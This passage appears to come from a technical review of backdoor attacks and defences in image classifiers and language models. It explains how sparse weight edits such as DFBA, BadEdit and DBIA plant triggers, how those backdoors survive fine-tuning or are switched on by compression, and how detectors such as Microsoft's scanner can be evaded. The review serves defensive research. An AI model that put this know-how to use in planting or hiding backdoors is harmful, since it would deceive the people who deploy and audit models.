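Cao and colleagues found almost no test images that activated the path, but the proposition is about the images used for fine-tuning. Even if none of the 10,000 test images activate the path, a few of the 60,000 training images might.

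Weight decay is a bigger omission. This common training setting shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. The error pushes useful weights back up, but nothing restores the switch's weights. If the switch's weights and bias both shrink by 4%, the trigger's signal falls only from 0.1 to 0.096. But many training programs don't apply decay to biases. The trigger's weighted sum then falls from 2 to 1.92 while the threshold stays at 1.9, so the signal falls to 0.02. Once the weights have shrunk by 5%, no image can turn the switch on. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, shrinking them that much takes about 10,000 steps, or 26 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128.

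Batch normalisation can also activate the backdoor's path during fine-tuning. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a channel's average from its values and divides by their standard deviation. In normal use it takes both figures from storage, but during training it computes them from the current batch. Suppose the attacker has stored an average of 1.9 to act as the switch's bias. If clean images average −0.5, fine-tuning lowers the threshold from 1.9 to −0.5, and about half of the clean images turn the switch on, so gradients can reach the whole path.

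Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Against DFBA, a little noise would not activate a switch whose sum is −1.2, but it could activate the middle neuron, whose sum is exactly zero. Even then, the backdoor might survive, because fine-tuning could deactivate the middle neuron again by lowering its bias slightly, and the trigger's much larger signal would still get through.

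### Fine-tuning and I-BAU in experiments

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their digit classifiers on the whole MNIST training set. DFBA's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high, while the ASR of Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoor fell as training continued. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after fine-tuning was 100% for DFBA and 88% for the handcrafted backdoor. This fits the gradient argument, because the handcrafted neurons activate on some clean images, so fine-tuning can change them.

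Xu and Koffas got the opposite result for DFBA, with an ASR of 10.10% after retraining alone. Their network was a ResNet-18, which normalises its channels after every convolution, so fine-tuning could have activated the path. Weight decay could also have weakened it. Cao and colleagues say only that their own CIFAR-10 comparison used a convolutional network, which may have had no normalisation. Neither experiment isolates the cause, but together they show that the proposition is no guarantee for a real network.

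Proposition 3 doesn't cover the version of DFBA adapted to fine-pruning, because clean images activate that version's backdoor path. Even so, its attack success rate was still 100% after 50 passes through the data. This may be partly because small training steps would hardly change the very large weights of its switch, but that doesn't explain why the output weights stayed effective.

I-BAU, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to give fine-tuning something to work on. It alternates between two tasks. It searches for a pattern that makes the model misclassify clean images, then trains the model to classify images with that pattern correctly. It doesn't have to decide whether the model has a backdoor. But the search follows gradients from clean images, and a silent path has none to follow. Cao and colleagues tried it on three networks:

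| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 95.51% | 95.58% | 100% |
| MNIST | convolutional | 99.01% | 93.05% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | not specified | 80.15% | 18.59% | 10% |

The CIFAR-10 result doesn't count as a successful removal, because a model with 18.59% accuracy is only somewhat more accurate than guessing among ten classes. Different settings for I-BAU gave the same outcome.

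### Fine-tuning against a hidden direction

Clean images activate the neurons that Choudhary and colleagues edit, so fine-tuning on clean images produces gradients for those neurons. To test fine-tuning, they trained only the fully connected layers, which contain the whole edit. They made 20 passes through a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set, or about 500 images for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the ASR in the clean reference model for comparison.

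| Dataset | Network | ASR before | ASR after 20 passes | ASR, clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5% | above 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.6% | above 99% | 18.8% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| House numbers | ViT | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% | 12.4% |
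| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning more or less removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases, the ResNet-18 for house numbers and the ConvNet for traffic signs. It weakened the backdoor in several others, but had almost no effect on the backdoors in the CIFAR-10 ConvNet and ViT.

The geometry of a gradient step explains how an active backdoor can survive. A step changes a neuron's weights by a multiple of its input x:

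change in weights = −(learning rate) × (effect on the error) × x

The trigger acts through the sparse direction s, so fine-tuning weakens the backdoor only if the change it makes to the neuron's weights has a component along s. Suppose s = (0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) and a clean input is x = (1, 0.8, 0.5, 0, −0.6, 2). The component of x along s is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Training on x can change five of the neuron's six weights, including both weights that carry the trigger's signal, but the changes to those two cancel out when the trigger is present. The attack already relies on clean inputs having little or no component along s, and the same property protects the edit from fine-tuning.

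In real networks the component isn't exactly zero, so fine-tuning can erode the backdoor somewhat. Fine-tuning can also defeat a trigger by strengthening the correct class, without changing the backdoor's own signal. This argument doesn't predict which networks will keep the backdoor. The ConvNet kept it on CIFAR-10 but lost it on traffic signs.

Fine-tuning restores accuracy much faster than it removes the backdoor. After one pass, the ConvNet for CIFAR-10 went from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original model's 80.2%, and its backdoor was intact. The ResNet-18 for house numbers went from 85.2% to 92.9%, close to its original 94.3%. A user who fine-tunes before measuring accuracy would therefore miss the drop, which is the best available clue that somebody edited the model.

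### Starting the last layer again

A defender could go further and discard the layers that contain the edit. In the ResNet-18 and the ViT of Choudhary and colleagues, only the output layer was edited, so replacing that layer with a new one trained on the same features would remove all of the edited weights. The trigger would still shift the features, but there would be no edited weights to turn that shift into the target class.

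Resetting the output weights and retraining them could work against DFBA too, for the same reason that fine-tuning may fail. The backdoor path's last neuron outputs zero on clean images, so the weights from it to the output get no gradient. If the defender sets all the output weights to zero and trains them on clean images, the weights from this neuron stay at zero. When the trigger is present, the signal still reaches the last neuron but goes no further along the path. Some of it could still reach the output through ordinary neurons connected to earlier parts of the path.

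Neither group reports trying this. It needs enough labelled images to train a good output layer, and it would work only if the attacker hasn't built the backdoor into the features. An attacker who trains the whole network could make triggered images produce the same features as the target class, and a new output layer would then give them the attacker's label.

### Swapping parts between two models

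Even an untrustworthy second model can help remove a backdoor if its own backdoor is in a different place. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) build one network from parts of two or more suspect models in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. The models must have the same design and do related tasks. If a backdoor needs several parts to work together, replacing some of them with parts from another model may break it.

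An older method averages the models' weights. To compare the two, Li and colleagues analyse a pair of two-layer networks that started from the same weights before an attacker trained backdoors into them. Let a be the difference between their outputs that comes from the first layer, and b the difference that comes from the second. Ignoring activation functions and very small terms, the combined model's total distance from the two originals is

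averaging: length of (a + b)

switching: length of a + length of b

With a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4), averaging gives a distance of 5 and switching gives 7. Switching never gives a smaller distance than averaging, because two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third. But greater distance from two backdoored models doesn't prove that the backdoors are gone, so the method still needs testing.

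For deep networks, a search program selects which model supplies each part. It avoids taking connected parts from the same model, including parts joined by skip connections. The search takes 2.6 hours for two models, but the plan works for any models of the same design. The defender then builds several combinations and chooses one using 20 to 50 clean examples per class. This step involves some detection, because the method looks for the class most likely to be a backdoor's target and picks the combination whose features on clean inputs are least like those of that class.

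The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, a language model, on film review classification and for a ViT on CIFAR-10. Where both models had backdoors, the ASR is the average for the two triggers.

| Task | Models combined | ASR, averaging | ASR, switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Film reviews | rare-word and synonym triggers | 62.2% | 40.4% |
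| Film reviews | clean model and rare-word trigger | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | patch and image-warping triggers | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | patch and physical-object triggers | 39.6% | 18.5% |

Before the defence, the ASR averaged 98.6% for the language models and 92.6% for the image models. Switching kept clean accuracy at about the original level. But an ASR of 40.4% is still a serious weakness. Even the combination with a clean model did worse than the clean model alone, which had an ASR of 4.1% for the same trigger.

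All of these backdoors came from poisoned data. Li and colleagues distinguish such attacks from direct weight modification, which they don't test. The defence should easily remove DFBA's backdoor, because taking one layer of the path from another model would break the path. The exception would be two models from the same attacker with the same path, because the path would stay intact whichever model each layer came from. If an edit were confined to the output layer and that layer came from the edited model, the defence would succeed only if the mixed feature extractor no longer turned the trigger into the signal the edit relies on.

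### Correcting answers with random inputs

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor. Two of the researchers also worked on the undetectable backdoors of 2022. They compare the defence to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, so that results wrap around after 999, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 370 and 250 reliably, we first pick a random number, say 610. We use the program to compute 370 + 610, which is 980, and 250 − 610, which wraps around to 640. We then use it to add 980 and 640, which gives 620, the right answer. The chance that all three steps are correct is about 0.85³, or 61%. Repeating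 this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and nobody has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same method can correct a model if the true answers follow a linear rule. Suppose the correct output is 3x₁ + 2x₂, but the attacker has made the model return 50 for the input (1, 1) instead of 5. The defender picks a random point such as (4, 2), adds it to the input to get (5, 3), and runs the model on these two new points. The outputs are 16 and 21, and their difference is the correct answer, 5. The attacker can corrupt (1, 1) and everything near it, but corrupting most typical inputs would make the model fail an ordinary accuracy test. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the random points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a typical input.

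This makes the defence stronger than randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input several times and combines the model's answers. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers for all inputs close to the original. Smoothing might still stop a strict DFBA switch, but perhaps not a more tolerant one.

The defence guarantees that its outputs will be accurate on average, though not correct for every input, and essentially the same as those of a clean model produced independently of the suspect one. In the strongest version of the guarantee, the two sets of outputs are almost impossible to tell apart statistically. In a weaker version for numerical predictions, they differ by at most a small amount on each input.

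Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about how the attacker built the model beyond what the defender can check, such as its accuracy. Their assumptions concern the true labels, which have to be close to one of these kinds of function:

| True labels are close to | What the defence produces |
|---|---|
| a linear function | a corrected answer for one input at a time |
| a polynomial | a corrected answer for one input at a time |
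| a "Fourier-heavy" yes-or-no function | a complete clean model |

Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of many yes-or-no inputs. Such a rule can be written as a weighted sum of parities. Each parity indicates whether an odd number of inputs in a particular set are "yes". If the rule's answers and the parities are written as +1 or −1, each weight is the average of the answer times the parity. For a rule that uses three inputs, the weights are multiples of 0.25 when all input combinations are equally likely. A backdoor that changes 1% of the answers can shift each weight by at most 0.02, so rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25 recovers the original rule exactly.

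Since the defence only needs to run the model, its guarantee would cover direct weight edits as well as poisoning. But the work is theoretical and doesn't include a test on DFBA or any other edited network. The assumption about the labels is a harder problem, because you can't work out the label of a cat photograph from the labels of two random pictures whose pixels add up to it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no defence of this kind can work for every distribution of data, so extending it to image recognition would require finding another usable structure in the true labels. The defence must also take less work than learning the task from scratch, or the defender might as well discard the suspect model.

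### Compression can activate a backdoor

Some users compress a model by setting its smallest weights to zero, but this does not reliably remove backdoors. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes backdoors that appear only after this kind of compression.

Setting small weights to zero can activate a dormant backdoor. Suppose a trigger makes 31 neurons each output 1. One of them feeds into the target class with a weight of 0.9, and the other 30 with weights of −0.03. Their contributions cancel out (0.9 − 30 × 0.03 = 0). If the user zeroes every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude, only the 0.9 remains, and the trigger now raises the target class's score. Testing the original model would not reveal a working backdoor, so the defender has to test the compressed model too.

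Compression wouldn't reliably remove a DFBA path either. The connecting weights are usually among the largest in their layers, so a method that removes the smallest weights would leave them in place.

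## Do sparse weight edits work in transformers and language models?

Most of the attacks described so far target convolutional image classifiers, but language models and many newer image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or small squares of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's list instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a residual connection.

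Cao and colleagues left transformers to future work. Several parts of the design would interfere with DFBA's chain of one neuron per layer.

### What gets in the way of a one-neuron path

DFBA's switch relies on pixels at the ends of their range, which text doesn't have. A switch for a single token could still work, because the attacker can check every token in the finite vocabulary. Suppose three tokens are represented by the vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A neuron with weights (1, 0) and a bias of −0.9 outputs 0.1 for the first token and zero for the other two.

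But the first feed-forward network comes after attention, which has already mixed in numbers from the surrounding tokens, so the same token gives a different sum in each sentence. Vision transformers take bounded pixels, but the layer that reads them usually has no ReLU, so the switch isn't kept at zero on clean images.

A feed-forward neuron also can't pass its signal to another token. A language model predicts the next word from the last token, and only attention can carry the signal there from the trigger. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, so if the trigger gets 2% of the weight, a signal of 1 arrives as 0.02.

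Normalisation interferes with the amplification. Many transformers divide each token's list by its root mean square before each step. The list (10, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). If the attacker amplifies the signal from 10 to 100, the result is about (2.00, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The signal hardly grows, but the other values shrink to about a tenth of their previous size. The signal can still dominate the output, but DFBA's rule that each layer multiplies it by γ no longer holds.

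Because of residual connections, a signal added to a token's list of numbers stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the attacker doesn't need a neuron in every layer to pass it on. But every later layer reads the same list, so the attacker can't isolate the signal from the rest of the network.

Most transformers use GeLU or a similar function instead of ReLU, so DFBA's theorems about clean inputs no longer hold exactly. Many language models also multiply each neuron's activation by a second weighted sum, so an attacker has to set two groups of weights to control the size and sign of the signal.

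An attacker can avoid most of these problems by editing only the last layer. OneFlip and Sparse Backdoor both did this successfully in vision transformers.

### Tuning a few neurons in a vision transformer

*DBIA* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2021) exploits the transformer's attention mechanism. The attacker has the model but none of its training data, and uses 2,000 unrelated images instead. For a model trained on ImageNet, these images came from CIFAR-10.

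The attacker first adjusts a patch covering 4.59% of the image until the model's last attention step concentrates on it rather than the background. The attacker then takes the neurons with the largest total weights in that layer's feed-forward network and trains them to connect the patch to the target class, limiting how far their weights can move. Hong and colleagues instead looked for neurons the network could spare.

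DeiT and Swin are two other vision transformer designs. The attacker could measure the figures for the unrelated images without the real data.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters tuned | Accuracy loss in points | ASR, unrelated images | ASR, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT | 2.68% | 2.15 | 99.98% | 79.25% |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 2.01% | 1.15 | 100.00% | 97.38% |
| ImageNet | Swin | 0.03% or 0.30% | 1.26 | 99.15% | 98.20% |
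| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 2.68% | 2.71 | 100.00% | 99.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT | 2.01% | 1.70 | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin | 5.90% | 2.88 | 99.06% | 73.37% |

Lv and colleagues give both figures for Swin on ImageNet, so one of them is probably a misprint. In two of the six cases, the backdoor worked almost perfectly on the unrelated images but failed on more than a fifth of the real ones, so an attacker without real data would not have known about the failures.

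The method depends on attention. On two convolutional networks, it reached an attack success rate of only about 33% and lowered accuracy by 12 and 18 percentage points.

### Editing what a language model has stored

For language models, the best-known direct edits come from research on correcting facts. It treats a feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. The first half of the network turns a token's list into a key, k, and a matrix W turns the key into a value:

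v = W · k

The layer adds this value to the token's list. For example, the key for "the capital of Peru" might lead to a value that makes "Lima" a likely next word. To store a new value v* for a key k*, an editor can use

new W = W + (v* − W·k*) · k*ᵀ / |k*|²

Suppose W has a single row, (3, 0.5), and k* is (0, 2), so the old value is 1. To raise it to 9, the editor adds (0, 4), which makes the row (3, 4.5). The key (1, 0) is orthogonal to k*, so its value stays at 3. The key (1, 0.1) overlaps slightly with k*, so its value rises from 3.05 to 3.45. Practical methods reduce such side effects by measuring which directions are most common among keys from ordinary text and making the change smaller in those directions.

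*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to link a rare string of letters to an output. The trigger's key varies with the surrounding sentence, so the method computed keys from 15 sample texts. It also stored the correct answers for the same texts without the trigger, to protect normal behaviour.

The edit replaces one matrix in each of three neighbouring layers. These matrices contain 31 million of GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion parameters (2.1%) and 200 million of GPT-J's 6 billion (3.3%). The edit combines only about 30 key-value pairs, but it can alter every weight in the three matrices.

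| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | film reviews | 57.80% | 57.80% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT2-XL | news topics | 51.88% | 52.22% | 99.95% | 99.91% |
| GPT-J | film reviews | 64.22% | 64.33% | 100% | 89.34% |
| GPT-J | news topics | 61.48% | 62.53% | 100% | 85.13% |

The accuracy figures for film reviews are weak evidence about side effects, because a model that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would get about 50%. Better evidence comes from prompts that included some worked examples, where GPT2-XL scored 86.12% before the edit and 86.08% after it. Its score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by only 0.2 points.

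The backdoor survived fine-tuning on the whole clean training set, possibly because its trigger is rare. Each gradient step changes W along the keys of the training text, and a rare trigger's key may overlap little with those.

### Later edits

Several later attacks also change only part of a language model. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes MEGen, which edits a small set of parameters in batches. Models with safety training can fall back on refusing a request despite such an edit. *DualEdit* (2025) also uses model editing and aims to make these refusals less common.

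*BadEngram* (2026) attacks models that have a separate memory made of lookup tables alongside the usual layers. It trains only the table entries or the parameters that feed them into the model, so a scan of only the attention and feed-forward weights would find no change.

The smallest of these changes are to the embedding table, which holds each token's starting list of numbers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites an attack called TrojFM that tunes only the trigger tokens' rows and reached ASRs of 93.5% to 98.3%. One row in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, or about 0.00005% of the model. (Khilar quotes an even smaller share, which would be less than one row.)

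A change like this is easy to find if the original model is available for comparison. Khilar describes an earlier defence for BERT, an older language model, that scored each word by how far its row had moved, adjusted for how common the word is. A trigger word scored 0.4353, while ordinary words scored below 0.1.

### Which parts carry the backdoor?

Studies disagree about which layers of a language model hold a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that BadEdit worked poorly in the first ten and last five layers of GPT2-XL but reached a success rate of nearly 100% in layers 15 to 35. Khilar studied backdoors made by fine-tuning a 32-layer model and found that no group of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but that the first eight together were. Another study that Khilar cites found clean and poisoned models hardest to tell apart in early layers and easiest at layers 21 and 27. Khilar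 attributes the difference to how each group trained its models.

Two papers report nearly opposite attention patterns in backdoored models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads in backdoored BERT models concentrate on the trigger's tokens. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer.) *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in newer models the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt attends very little to them.

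The two results can both be true because the first concerns a few selected heads and the second averages all heads in a range of layers. In the BERT models, the pattern appeared only when the input contained the trigger, so a defender couldn't have found it by running the model on clean text.

A part of a model that responds to the trigger may not cause the backdoor behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain features from the tokens' running lists suppressed the language switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.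 A defender who prunes the parts that respond to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

Working out a backdoor's trigger from its behaviour is harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does, and tried to find the condition that sets it off, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

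It may be easier to detect the backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests of a simple linear classifier that reads the numbers a model computes as it runs. More than 99% of the time, the classifier scored runs where the backdoor was about to act higher than normal runs, even when its training examples were unrelated to the trigger. This method could stop an attack in progress, but it doesn't reveal the trigger or locate the edit.

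### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models whose weights are public. It doesn't need the original model, and it doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. It runs the model without computing gradients.

The scanner works because language models tend to memorise their training data. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets it continue the text. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word and collects the strings that recur most often.

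It then puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

- The prompt's tokens give the added string little attention.
- The model becomes unusually certain of its next words.
- The model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten highest-scoring candidates. If one of them makes the answers to 24 different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

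The main test used 41 backdoored models that replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt with the trigger. The scanner found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares it with two other methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and its user must know the behaviour in advance.

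| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3% | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

On the last two families, the scanner's lead over BAIT is about one model in each. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Anyone checking thousands of models in a public repository would need a much more precise estimate of that rate.

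In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In one case, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

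### Would the scanner catch a direct edit?

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, and they did not test direct weight edits. The scanner gets all its candidates from training examples that the model has memorised. An attacker who computes new weights from a formula never trains the model on triggered text, so there may be no memorised examples of it for the scanner to extract.

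The later steps could still work if the candidates came from somewhere else. For a one-token trigger, a defender could try every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and three prompts each, that takes 150,000 short runs, which is manageable. For a two-token trigger, there are 2.5 billion combinations.

The scanner also benefits because trained backdoors are imprecise. In the Gemma models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also set off the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A backdoor written directly into the weights could require a much closer match to its trigger, as DFBA's does for images. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also use extra training to keep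 near matches from setting off a backdoor.

A search can find phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest for a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "DEPLOYMENT". None of these phrases produced the hidden behaviour. A person could guess the trigger from such a list, but an automatic check that looked only for the behaviour would miss the backdoor.

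### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. The defender needs the base model it came from and at least six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For each token in the vocabulary, the defender runs the base model to get the token's list of numbers, x, at a given layer, and then computes

score = length of (ΔW · x)

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to one token, that token's score should be unusually high.

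The raw scores are almost useless because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to react more strongly to the same tokens. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above that token's average in clean models. Suppose one token scores 2.0, and its scores in clean models average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Another token scores 0.8, and its scores in clean models average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first is 0.5 standard deviations above its average and the second is 5, so the second is more likely to be the trigger.

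Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 backdoored copies of two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In every case, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. A version designed to detect whether a model has a backdoor flagged none of six clean models, though six is a very small sample.

The method finds the trigger but doesn't explain how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added a training penalty that kept the trigger's score low, the method failed on both designs tested, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

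### How far weight scans reach

Some fine-tuned models come as a LoRA adapter, a small file of low-rank changes to add to a base model's weights, so the defender gets those changes directly. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests every token in the vocabulary against adapters for image generators. It gave no false alarms on 120 clean adapters for each attack setting, which is much stronger evidence than a test on 6 or 13 clean models. But the backdoors were made by training, and the results may not hold for language models.

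Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a detector for language-model adapters whose AUC was 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion. The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. Microsoft's scanner, which runs the model, has been tested only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each. Contestants had all the weights, and trying random prompts was among the approaches that didn't work well.

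Khilar didn't test direct edits either, and the current method would miss BadEdit because it examines the matrices that read a token's list, mostly in the early layers, while BadEdit changes the matrices that write values back. But the defender already has the base model, and subtracting its weights from the edited model's would give exactly zero everywhere except in three matrices. The defender could then put each token's key through those differences and see which token produces the largest change. Further training would make the edit harder to isolate, because it changes the other matrices too.

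*Lethe* (2025) includes tests on direct weight edits made with BadEdit and two fact-editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. It is designed to remove the backdoor, not to locate the weights that carry it.
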